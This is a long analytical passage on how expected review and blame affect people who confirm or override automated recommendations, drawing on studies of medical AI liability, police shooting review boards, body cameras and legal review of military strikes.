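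The warning is reasonable but goes somewhat beyond the data. Observers rated how much the actor contributed, not how much blame they deserved, and did not give higher ratings on average. They had also watched a hundred decisions with each system, most of them correct, whereas an investigator usually starts from one that went wrong. Being watched had no apparent effect on the actors, whose behaviour closely matched that of people in an earlier experiment without observers. But the observer was a fellow student with no power over them.

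### The full tank of milk

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, the same research group (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) asked about a mistake with actual costs at an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors there alert an operator when a milk tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk.

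Flushing a full tank costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Climbing up to inspect a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 in lost production. Under the threshold formula, the operator should flush the tank whenever the probability that it is empty exceeds 5,040 / (5,040 + 750), or about 87 per cent. Alerts are correct 99.975 per cent of the time, while operators estimated that they remembered which tanks were full correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Even if an operator remembers a tank as full, it is about 99.8 per cent likely to be empty after an alert. He should therefore flush it, and by the researchers' measure he bears no responsibility for the occasional disaster.

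In a questionnaire, Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five employees. In one, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the respondents thought he had acted mostly correctly. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. In another incident, the operator suspected a false alert and checked the tank, which cost 750 shekels, and found it empty. Most respondents thought he had acted properly, though three still held him responsible for the delay.

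If military reviewers judged as these employees did, review would raise the supervisor's threshold, because the employees blamed an operator more for obeying a false alarm than for doubting a true one. But the comparison is weak, because only five people answered, as the researchers stress, and the losses differed greatly between the incidents. Nobody judged an operator who had ignored a correct alert and caused serious harm, which is the mistake that corresponds to letting the truck bomb through.

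The managers may also have had a point. In the first incident, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was elsewhere in the plant. The researchers' calculation assumed that the operator could only flush the tank or spend fifteen minutes inspecting it, but the shift supervisor said the operator could have called him and asked. Like the supervisor's call to the liaison officer, that check would have been quick and might have settled the matter. A reviewer who blames someone for omitting it is therefore not necessarily unfair.

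### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Mock jurors have judged a closer equivalent of both mistakes. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had a representative sample of 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. Her doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

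In every version of the experiment, the doctor either accepted AI advice that was wrong for the patient or rejected advice that was right. Participants judged the rejections more harshly. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting its advice scored 5.77 and rejecting it scored 3.87. When it recommended the unusual dose, accepting scored 5.09 and rejecting scored 4.55.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and added German members of the public and German doctors. In German courts, no lay jury decides whether a doctor was negligent, and court-appointed medical experts have a large say. The table compares the ratings for cases in which the AI recommended standard care.

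| Who judged | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 1.90 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 0.51 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 0.72 |

Experts also judged the override more harshly, which matters because the officers who review a strike will be professionals too. But the gap between Americans' ratings of overriding and accepting was much smaller in the second survey, and it may have changed again since. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three later groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice about the same.

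Participants seem to have cared about ordinary practice as well as whether the doctor followed the machine. A doctor who rejected the machine's standard advice departed from both, because he gave his patient five times the normal dose. Participants were most lenient when he had followed both. Ordinary practice for the supervisor depends on her unit. If her colleagues nearly always confirm hostile calls, she departs from both the software and custom when she overrides one. If the custom is to hold fire until a second source confirms the threat, she may have to choose between the software and the custom, and the later surveys suggest that neither choice would protect her much from blame.

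Radiologists face a similar problem when an AI has examined the same scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, published in NEJM AI. Participants judged a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Lead author Michael Bernstein says that missing something AI correctly finds could be legally worse than missing it with no AI.

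A supervisor who rejects a machine's correct hostile call is in much the same position as a radiologist who misses an abnormality that AI flagged. By that analogy, introducing the software would increase the blame the supervisor expects for a missed attack, even if she examines the video exactly as before. Agreeing with the machine may not protect her much. According to notes by Code & Cure, a podcast about AI in medicine, the radiologist gained little protection from blame when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

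AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that people judged a radiologist less severely for disagreeing with the AI if they learned how often it makes errors. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that 13 in 100 hostile calls at this level of confidence are wrong should expect a good supervisor to reject some of them, while one who sees only "87 per cent" and the damage from the attack may wonder why she ignored the warning.

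Blame also depended on whether the doctor looked twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later mock trial in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, about 75 per cent of participants found the radiologist at fault if he had read the scan once, and 53 per cent if he had read it twice. He missed the bleed in both versions, so participants gave him credit for a second reading that had not caught it. A supervisor who understood this might replay the video mainly to have the replay logged.

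All these participants judged fictional doctors, and most were laypeople deciding what was reasonable or who was liable. They heard no expert witnesses, and the only victim was a patient. A military review might concern a dead driver nobody on the base knew, or dead soldiers the reviewers may have known well. That difference could affect blame more than anything the experiments tested.

### Firing and holding fire

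Omission bias, a well-known finding in moral psychology, points in the opposite direction from the medical results. People usually blame someone more for causing harm by acting than for allowing the same harm by doing nothing. Most people would think worse of a man who poisons his rival's soup than of one who notices that it is poisoned and keeps quiet. If reviewers think this way, they should blame a supervisor more for firing on a water truck than for letting a bomb through, and her threshold for firing should rise.

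The medical experiments barely compare blame for acting with blame for failing to act. In the cancer experiment, the doctor prescribes a dose whatever he decides, so either mistake is an action. The radiologist fails to act, and people blamed him more when a machine had told him to act. This suggests that a clear warning can reduce the leniency people usually show towards inaction.

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises an experiment in which a drone pilot must choose between launching a strike that could kill a child and cancelling it, which risks a terrorist attack. Participants held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, the reverse of omission bias. When an AI or an autonomous drone made the decision, participants blamed it similarly for either choice.

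People might judge the pilot this way because they see launching as his job and cancelling as the choice he has to explain. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, gives some support to this idea. In three studies with 628 participants and stories about self-driving cars, medicine and military decisions, blame depended on who had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. A supervisor's expected blame would then depend on what people think she is there to do. If they think she is there to stop enemy attacks, they will blame her for overriding the machine, but if they think she is there to catch its mistakes, they will blame her for agreeing. Armed forces that describe the human check as a safeguard for civilians would encourage the second view, while a commander who praises fast confirmations would encourage the first, and both can happen in the same unit.

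Design also affects which choice counts as an action. The supervisor's weapon fires only if she confirms, so holding fire is the passive option. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes American Patriot missile crews in the war with Iraq who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. If a weapon fires unless somebody stops it, a supervisor can agree by doing nothing but must act to override. Omission bias would then make reviewers more lenient towards wrongful strikes, even though the harm is the same.

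Inquiries followed when the crew of the American warship Stark failed to stop an attack in 1987 and when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner a year later, so a supervisor has precedents for fearing either kind of mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls this a moral crumple zone, because the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. The first example assumed instead that reviewers would partly blame the software for a wrongful strike.

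Studies of traffic accidents fit her argument. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about a crash involving a partly automated car and rated how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were, and how able the driver was to take control. According to an abstract published by PAVE, they mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

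Supervision may attract blame. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged supervisors more responsible for a wrongful act, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI or robot was supervised than when it acted entirely by itself. This is partly fair, because the supervisor at the console has a real choice, but it becomes unfair when ninety seconds and a poor video leave her little chance of catching the error.

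Not all the evidence supports Elish. Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether the parties were human or machine. If that holds for a strike, clear evidence that the software was faulty should reduce the blame on the supervisor. But participants in that research learned from a story who had broken a norm. An investigator has to establish it, and it may be much easier to show that the supervisor did not make a telephone call than to show why the software misread a truck.

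The blame a supervisor expects may also differ from the blame she gets. Cummings argues that a computer can act as a "moral buffer", because operators may feel that the machine is in charge and that they are less accountable for what it does. She bases this argument on earlier research and did not test it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Don't blame me* by asking 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In ten emergencies, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action, and an AI had restricted them to six, four or two options, or only one. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash.

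Faas and colleagues found that participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with two or more. Within the latter group, the number of options made no significant difference, which suggests that the choice between confirming and rejecting could be enough to preserve a sense of responsibility. That may not apply if a supervisor feels that nobody in her position would ever reject a call. Participants rated their own responsibility, the system's and its developer's, but no outsiders judged the participants.

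A gap between the blame a supervisor expects and the blame she would actually receive can change her decision. Suppose she expects blame of 10 for a wrongful strike, because the software made the call, and 50 for a wrong override. Her threshold for firing is then 0.44, so she fires on the truck that has a 0.5 chance of being hostile. If reviewers would actually assign 50 for the wrongful strike as well, a threshold based on that blame would be 0.55, and she would have held fire. She learns this at the inquiry, when it can affect only her next decision.

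### What people think a reviewer will respect

A supervisor who doesn't know how reviewers would treat each mistake has to guess, and she may guess that they trust the software. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) found signs of this among 410 people recruited online. Participants estimated the value of a house they imagined owning. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others had to report its value on a loan application, where a loan officer might question the figure. All of them then saw a second estimate, always 6 per cent below their own, from either an estate agent or an algorithm, and gave a final answer.

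Among participants who received the algorithm's estimate without any information about its accuracy, those applying for a loan moved 72 per cent of the way towards it, while those deciding whether to sell moved 53 per cent. The researchers had not predicted this. They suspected that people who answer to others value an algorithm because it looks objective, so they ran a second experiment within the loan scenario. Participants whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm over the estate agent more than those whose goal was to be accurate.

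So accountability may make people rely on a machine because its advice is easy to defend, whether or not it is good. This resembles defensive conformity, except that the participants were not told what the loan officer thought of algorithms. The evidence is modest. Participants in the loan scenario reported only slightly more pressure to justify themselves (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale), and their answers could not be checked because the house had no true value. Applying for a loan also differs from selling a house in other ways that could affect how people use advice.

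Other participants learned that 90 per cent of the algorithm's estimates were accurate. Reliance on it was then nearly the same in both situations, at 70 per cent for the loan and 65 per cent for the sale. The gap closed mainly because people in the sale situation relied on the algorithm more, while loan applicants relied on it about as much as before. Showing the supervisor how often the software is right might help her set a sensible threshold, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that she would be less inclined to use the software to avoid blame.

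## What happens when police know that their use of force will be reviewed?

Police officers sometimes have seconds to decide whether to shoot someone, and they usually know their department will review the decision. Researchers have studied boards that judge every shot, forms officers must fill in after pointing a gun, and body cameras.

### A rule and a review board in New York

In August 1972 the New York City Police Department tightened its rules on shooting and set up a board to judge every shot its officers fired. *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (Fyfe, 1978) analysed 4,904 reports that officers filed between 1971 and 1975 after firing a gun or suffering a serious assault. The officer had fired in 3,827 of them.

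Until 1972 New York officers could shoot to defend life or to arrest people for certain violent felonies, and they had little to fear from the courts. Fyfe cites research in which only three of 1,500 police shooters received criminal punishment. The 1972 order required officers to try every other reasonable means first. It banned warning shots, and it banned shooting at a moving vehicle unless the people inside were using deadly force other than the vehicle itself. Under that rule an officer could not have fired at the supervisor's truck merely because it was driving at him.

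The department's highest-ranking officer chaired the board, which could question witnesses, the shooter and his commander. The table gives weekly averages before and after the order.

| Weekly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who fired, for any reason | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| Officers who fired to defend life | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Officers who fired to prevent or end a crime | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Officers who fired by accident | 0.7 | 1.1 |
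| Opponents wounded | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Opponents killed | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Officers injured in the line of duty | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The number of officers who fired fell by about 30 per cent. Shots to prevent or end a crime, mostly at fleeing suspects, fell most steeply. That fall has little to do with premature commitment, because an officer who stops shooting at fleeing burglars after a ban may still judge them as he did before.

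Shots in defence of life are closer to the supervisor's decision, since the officer must judge whether someone is a threat. These fell by about a quarter. Excluding officers who fired only warning shots, they fell from 10.6 to 8.7 a week. Officers described their own reasons for shooting, and after 1972 they had more cause to describe a doubtful shot as self-defence. That would have raised the later figure, so the real fall may have been larger.

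Fyfe found that after the ban on warning shots, far more officers reported firing into the air by accident because they had "tripped on curbs" while chasing suspects. The board generally recommended discipline for a warning shot and retraining for an accident, so some of these officers had probably learned to report warning shots as accidents.

The larger problem is that the same order introduced both the rule and the board. Either one alone might have produced the same fall, and Fyfe had no other city to compare New York with. The nearest thing to a separate test came a year later, when a second order created local review boards and added only one new restriction, on shooting animals. The number of shooting incidents then fell for six months, and the number of officers firing fell for eight. Bringing review closer to the officers might explain this, but shootings were already falling, and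 the order may have worked mainly as a reminder of the rules. Fyfe thought that cold weather might also explain part of the drop, and he had too few observations to test it statistically.

The first order also followed an unusual peak in shootings, and peaks often subside on their own. Reported shooting incidents rose from 630 in 1971 to 803 in 1972. The number of officers who fired fell from 210 in May and June 1972 to 175 in July and August, although the order took effect only on 18 August. But the 448 incidents in 1975 were 29 per cent below the 1971 figure, so a return to normal is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

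By August 1976 the board had dealt with 2,155 shootings and found about 71 per cent of them within the law and the department's guidelines, so it wasn't especially harsh. It recommended retraining in about 18 per cent. About 9 per cent led to disciplinary recommendations or criminal charges, still a much greater risk than officers had faced from the courts.

### Reporting a gun that nobody fired

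According to *Progress toward national estimates of police use of force*, 96.4 per cent of American police agencies in a 2013 federal survey required officers to document the use of a firearm. Far fewer required a report when an officer pointed a gun at someone without firing. Requiring a report for pointing a gun makes officers account for an earlier decision that shapes the choice to shoot.

Jennings and Rubado (2017), in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, compared rates of fatal police shootings across agencies. In an article for the politics site Good Authority, they explain that they estimated rates for more than 1,100 city and county departments from 5,141 fatal shootings between 2000 and 2015. About 46 per cent of the departments required officers to file a report when they pointed a gun at someone. Those departments had significantly lower rates of fatal shootings, and no other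 policy they examined made a significant difference. They estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died over the period if the ten departments with the highest rates had adopted the rule.

Jennings and Rubado do not claim that the rule caused the difference. Their interviews suggest that agencies keen on good practice are most likely to adopt the rule, and such agencies may also train and supervise their officers better. The survey also recorded each agency's policy in 2013, but the deaths go back to 2000. A department that adopted the rule around 2009, as Norwich, Connecticut, did, would be counted as having it for about nine years when it didn't.

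Death counts also depend on what happens after an officer decides to shoot. *On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force in the United States* cites research by Daniel Nagin that found police shootings kill fewer people where access to trauma centres is better. Officers in a city with a good hospital could therefore shoot people as often as officers elsewhere but kill fewer of them.

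Dallas introduced the reporting rule on 1 January 2013. Shjarback, White and Bishopp (2021) studied its effect on all police shootings, fatal or not, and summarised their results in a newspaper article that the blog Grits for Breakfast (2021) reproduced. Shootings fell 15 per cent, from an average of 15.3 a year in 2003–2012 to 13.0 a year in 2013–2018. Using a statistical model, the researchers found a significant, gradual reduction, but it began only in late 2015.

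A delay of nearly three years weakens the case that the form itself made officers stop and think. The department's habits may have taken that long to change. But by late 2015, protests over police killings had made shootings a national issue, which could have affected Dallas officers even without the form.

Phoenix's rule requiring officers to document each time they point a gun at someone took effect on 19 August 2019, according to KJZZ's *New Rule* (2019). The city had 44 police shootings in 2018, against a yearly average of 21 from 2009 to 2017 (SouthGATV, *Phoenix police must now document each time they point their gun*). But it had only nine in 2019 before the rule took effect (Fronteras Desk, *Phoenix Starts Tracking When Police Officers Point Guns At People*, 2019). Anyone comparing 2018 with 2020 could therefore have mistakenly credited the rule with a fall that came before it.

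### Mistaking a phone for a gun

Shjarback and colleagues also counted the Dallas shootings in which an officer mistook another object, such as a phone, for a gun, which they call threat perception failures. These fell from 18 per cent of all shootings involving a real or supposed gun before the rule to 4 per cent after it.

The rate of mistaken shootings is the closest field measure of premature commitment, because an officer who mistakes a man's phone for a gun and shoots him has committed to a wrong judgment. The measure is inexact because an officer can look for as long as the situation allows and still be wrong, while one who decides too fast may happen to be right.

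The share of shootings that are mistakes can fall because officers get better at telling guns from phones, or because they demand more certainty before they fire. Suppose officers meet 100 people holding guns and 100 holding phones, and shoot 82 of those with guns and 18 of those with phones, so that 18 per cent of shootings are mistakes. If they demand more certainty and shoot 48 people with guns and 2 with phones, mistakes fall to 4 per cent of shootings, but the number of shootings halves. If they instead get better at telling guns from phones, and shoot 82 people with guns and 3 with phones, mistakes also fall to about 4 per cent, but the number of shootings drops by only 15 per cent.

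The Dallas figures look more like better perception, since the total fell by 15 per cent, but this inference is fragile. Some Dallas shootings involved neither a gun nor a supposed gun, and the number of armed people whom officers met may have changed. The counts are also small. Even if every shooting had involved a real or supposed gun, 18 per cent would be about 28 mistakes in ten years, and 4 per cent about three in six years. Two or three more mistakes after 2013 would have made the improvement look much smaller.

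The same pattern could also have appeared without officers getting better at recognizing threats. If the form made them keep their guns holstered when they had little reason to expect danger, they would have pointed guns at fewer people holding phones. Shjarback and colleagues say that they can only speculate about the mechanism. They suggest that officers may take more time to tell a real threat from a false one, but also that drawing a gun can leave an officer with fewer options.

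If the second suggestion is right, the rule works by preventing a small commitment that makes a larger one more likely. The supervisor makes a similar commitment when she tells her commander over the radio that the truck looks hostile.

### Cameras on uniforms

The best experimental evidence on police accountability comes from trials of body cameras. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras or not, and followed them for at least seven months. Officers with cameras used force and received complaints at about the same rates as officers without them, and the small differences were not statistically significant.

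This is a large trial with a fair comparison, and people who expect review to change behaviour should take it seriously. It might still understate what review can do, for several reasons. Officers who doubt that anyone will watch their recordings have little reason to feel accountable. Officers without cameras may also have worked alongside colleagues who wore them. And most uses of force are not shootings, which are too rare for a trial of this size to provide much evidence about them.

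An earlier experiment in Rialto, California, in 2012 had suggested that cameras calmed encounters, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*. Barak Ariel and colleagues, who ran that experiment, later conducted trials with several other police forces. Use of force fell where officers followed the rules on when to record and rose where they decided for themselves. The trials did not randomly assign officers to follow the recording rules, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

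The timing of the recording may explain the difference. An officer whose camera runs from the start knows about the review before the encounter begins, like the participants in Tetlock's murder-trial study who benefited from being warned early. An officer who switches it on once an argument has started may already have decided that the other person is the problem, and may mainly want a record that supports him. This is conjecture, and a suspect's reaction to a camera that suddenly starts recording could explain the difference equally well.

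The most recent review is less encouraging than the early camera studies. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, combined 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras. Officers or departments subject to a reform used force 11 per cent less often than the comparison groups, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 25 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise. The researchers would expect a new study of a similar reform to find anything from a 35 per cent fall to a 22 per cent rise. They give two possible reasons why camera studies disagree: officers have discretion over recording, and departments that adopted cameras early differ from those that adopted them late.

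Reforms appeared to work best on people who had chosen them. Force and complaints were 31 per cent lower in the two voluntary studies, both randomised trials, and almost unchanged in the ten compulsory studies. With only two voluntary studies, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Jefferys and colleagues suggest that motivated officers may think more consciously about whether to use force, which recalls the pilots who felt accountable and made fewer errors. Armed forces do not ask for volunteers when they introduce a log, so the compulsory studies are the better guide to what a supervisor would experience.

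### Do officers hesitate or withdraw?

Critics have long warned that review makes police afraid to act. Fyfe describes officers who opposed shooting rules because they expected others to take their time second-guessing split-second decisions. If the critics are right, officers might hesitate when someone is about to attack them, and get hurt. They might also avoid encounters, making fewer stops and arrests and so having fewer occasions to use force.

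It helps to write the number of shootings as a product:

shootings = *N* × *d* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of encounters, *d* is the share in which an officer points a gun, and *s* is the share of those pointings that end in a shot. Withdrawal lowers *N*. A reporting rule might lower *d*. Slower or better judgement at the last moment would show up in *s*, but so would a higher threshold for firing. A fall in shootings by itself can't tell these apart.

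In New York, arrests for violent felonies can stand in for *N*. They rose from 30,002 in 1971 to 38,922 in 1975, while the number of shooting incidents fell. The rate dropped from 2.1 incidents per 100 arrests to 1.2. Police were still confronting people suspected of violence, but they shot less often when they did. Fyfe could not separate *d* from *s* because he had no record of officers pointing guns without firing.

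A reporting rule creates that record. Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues, in *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, compared 207 Dallas shootings with 1,702 occasions when officers drew their guns but did not fire. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer had been injured, so officers did respond to real signs of danger. But a record that begins with the rule can't be used to measure how *d* or *s* changed when the rule took effect.

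In Chicago, *d* or *N* has risen under such a rule. Officers there pointed their guns at people 44 per cent more often in 2024 than in 2022, according to WTTW News' *The Number of Times CPD Officers Pointed Their Guns at People Increased* (2025). A deputy chief told a federal judge that the department had documented no unjustified pointing. If officers expect every report to pass review, they have little reason to fear censure. The volume of reports may also make close reading unlikely. San Francisco officers reported pointing their guns 3,130 times in the first 15 months of a similar rule, about seven times a day, according to Police Magazine's *Critics Slam San Francisco Police for Pointing Guns* (2017).

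The Washington trial also found no significant effect of cameras on other police activity, which is the closest we have to experimental evidence on withdrawal. So cameras and forms do not seem to make police withdraw. But the claim that scrutiny does so is often about much harsher conditions, such as the weeks after a notorious killing, when a city's officers expect outsiders to investigate them. We can infer little about those conditions from the effects of a routine form.

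Widespread public scrutiny has not obviously made police shoot less. The Center for Policing Equity examined policy changes after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and could not tell whether they had changed the rate of non-fatal injuries, because its estimate ranged from a 30 per cent fall to a 20 per cent rise. It also cites research showing that American police killed people at a higher rate in the four years after the murder. Changes in the number of encounters also make such figures hard to interpret. The National Policing Institute found in a statewide analysis that reports of force rose by about 9.5 per cent from 2021 to 2024, alongside similar rises in arrests and serious offences.

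Injuries to officers are the best available check on whether review causes dangerous hesitation, and they do not support the critics. In New York, line-of-duty injuries fell from 4.4 to 2.5 a week after the order, and deaths fell from 16 in the 85 weeks before it to 14 in the 176 weeks after. Jennings and Rubado found no relationship between the reporting rule and the rate at which officers were killed. In Dallas, the share of shootings in which an officer was injured fell slightly.

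Each of these figures has a weakness. The Black Liberation Army, a militant group, tried to assassinate New York police most often before the 1972 order, so injuries might have fallen without it. Officer deaths are rare, so a moderate increase is hard to detect across departments. The Dallas study covered only shootings, so it would omit an officer who hesitated, got hurt and never fired. Even so, if review had made officers much slower to defend themselves, at least one of the three should show a large rise in injuries.

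*On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force in the United States* argues for reducing the number of split-second decisions police face, partly by lowering their sense of urgency before they reach the suspect. De-escalation training tries to do this by teaching officers to keep their distance and talk, which gives them more time and options. Jefferys and colleagues describe a study in Camden, New Jersey, where force fell by about 40 per cent across the department after such training. However, the city had recently replaced its entire police force, and the study found no effect on individual officers. Two later randomised trials reported similar results, but the National Policing Institute found that compulsory use-of-force training brought no direct statewide reduction.

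### Distance, danger and a machine's first word

The supervisor can't use most of what police learn about slowing down. An officer can step behind a car, shout a question and watch how a man answers. The supervisor is watching a truck through a drone's camera, and the truck's speed determines how long she has to decide. But she has a telephone and a liaison officer with a list, while an officer facing a man with something in his hand seldom has anyone to ask. We can therefore learn almost nothing from police data about whether review makes people seek more evidence, which is where accountability helped students most.

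Police officers and the supervisor also face different levels of personal danger. An officer who wrongly decides that a man is harmless may die before any board meets, so fear inclines him to see a gun, and review can counteract this. The supervisor is safe at her console, though her colleagues at the gate are not. Review is therefore a larger part of what she personally stands to lose, and it may influence her more than it influences police, whether towards firing or holding fire.

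The lesson most likely to carry over to the console is that review may do more good when it covers an early step, such as pointing a gun, than when it covers only the shot. A police officer decides for himself to draw, but at the console the software takes the equivalent step when it marks the truck as hostile. The supervisor makes an early decision she could answer for if she has to aim the weapon herself, but not if it swings onto the truck automatically.

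A longer look might also have corrected a Dallas officer's mistake, because the phone was in front of him. The supervisor gets her first impression from the software. If she looks longer, she sees a poor video of a tarpaulin, which may never reveal an error that the software made from other data.

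## How do legal review and the prospect of prosecution affect a decision to strike?

Police officers answer to a board after they shoot, but a commander who plans an air strike can usually ask a military lawyer about it first. If the strike goes wrong, an investigator may read the lawyer's advice, so a commander who fears being judged later may use that advice differently from one who doesn't.

### What the law asks

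Many of the treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, list the main duties in its Article 57. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it, though its forces accept similar duties.

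Together these duties come close to a ban on premature commitment. Verifying a target means using the available evidence, and the duty to cancel means staying ready to revise. If the liaison officer calls back after the supervisor has confirmed the truck as a target but before the weapon fires, and his information shows that the truck is carrying water, she has to stop the weapon. What counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so a phone call that she could reasonably make in ninety seconds might not be feasible in ten.

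The law is much vaguer about her decision threshold. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is enough. Whether a 13 per cent chance of error is too much depends on her judgement and on the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when its members may fire.

Courts and investigators usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied an early version of this test to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not, but the judges acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him.

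This test looks like process accountability, which protects a careful person from blame for bad luck. It gives the supervisor a reason to telephone someone if reviewers consider what she could have found out in time, but not if they consider only what was on her screen. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the more demanding view in 2003, when it asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available.

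Article 85 of the protocol reserves its gravest category of breach for people who act wilfully, so an honest mistake does not normally qualify. Felter and Shapiro are therefore too broad when they write that failing to distinguish between civilian and military targets is a war crime under the protocol. To prove a breach in the gravest category, a prosecutor has to show that the supervisor acted wilfully. If she calls the liaison officer, hears that a delivery may be due and fires anyway, the recording shows that she knew of the danger, whereas if she never calls, it shows only that she was hasty.

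A frightened supervisor might decide it is safer not to call and ask. This would be poor reasoning, because the Yugoslavia tribunal treated recklessness as enough for guilt, and because the call might have stopped her from killing anyone. But fear of a criminal trial could still discourage the search for evidence that milder forms of review encourage. None of the experiments described so far tests this, because students who had to justify a judgement could not make matters worse for themselves by reading another document.

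### Two routes to a strike

American forces distinguish between strikes they plan in advance and strikes against targets that appear unexpectedly. For a planned strike, intelligence analysts spend days or longer building a file on what the target is, what it does for the enemy and what lies around it. Other staff check the intelligence, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike might harm.

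A lawyer then reads the file or hears a briefing based on it. She may find the strike lawful, unlawful, or lawful on conditions such as a smaller weapon, a different hour or another look at the building. She seldom works through all the raw intelligence, so she usually takes the file's facts as given. The commander makes the decision and can reject her advice, but if he strikes after she has told him it would be unlawful, her warning becomes useful evidence for a prosecutor.

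When a target appears without warning, the legal review and the decision to strike have to happen in minutes. Staff in an operations centre watch live video and pass brief reports to the officer on duty, and a lawyer in the room or on the telephone hears the same reports as everyone else. Soldiers defending themselves under fire may have no time to consult anyone.

| | Planned strike | Strike decided in minutes |
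|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | Analysts and planners | Staff on watch, or software |
| What the lawyer sees | A file, a casualty estimate and a proposed weapon | Live video and radio reports |
| What the lawyer can realistically change | The target, weapon, timing or conditions | Whether to wait or to check once more |
| Who decides | A commander with authority over that kind of target | The officer on duty, or a supervisor under standing rules |

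Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders at the appropriate level. It does not give the advisers a veto or require them to review every strike. The supervisor at the base will probably have no legal opinion on the truck. Her only contact with the law is through the rules of engagement, which a lawyer helped write months earlier, and her awareness that lawyers may read her log.

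### The lawyer as a reviewer

Nobody seems to have run an accountability experiment with military lawyers, so the laboratory conditions are only an analogy. The closest match to pre-decisional accountability is a lawyer who joins while analysts are still collecting evidence. If she asks on the first day how they would tell a weapons store from a grain store, they have a reason to look for evidence that distinguishes the two. They also know, before they have settled on anything, that they will have to answer her.

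By the time a lawyer receives a finished file, the analysts have put their names to the target and defended it in meetings. Research on commitment suggests that they will mostly respond to her questions by finding more support for their original conclusion. If she asks whether the building might store grain, they may return with another photograph of military trucks outside it and never check whether grain lorries also go there.

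The finished file probably opens with the conclusion that the building is a weapons store, so the lawyer reads the rest with that conclusion in mind, just as the supervisor watches the video with the 87 per cent figure in mind. Once she has approved the target, she has a position to defend. If a surveillance aircraft then shows children in the yard, carrying out the duty to cancel may depend on people who would have to admit that their file or their advice was wrong.

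Staff who have worked beside the same lawyer for months also know what she will ask, which makes her a known audience. If she always wants a second source, planners will always supply one, but this is only a formality if the second source is another system that analyses the same drone footage. The lawyer also knows what the commander wants, works on his staff and may depend on his good opinion, so she may shift her advice towards his view without being asked.

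In a hurried strike, a lawyer who hears of the truck after forty seconds has time for little legal analysis, but she can ask whether anyone has called the liaison officer, which might achieve more than a legal opinion. Skitka's on-screen reminders to verify a machine's directives had no effect on the students who saw them, but those reminders didn't require a reply, whereas someone in the room has to answer a lawyer's question.

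### Does clearance make people careful or comfortable?

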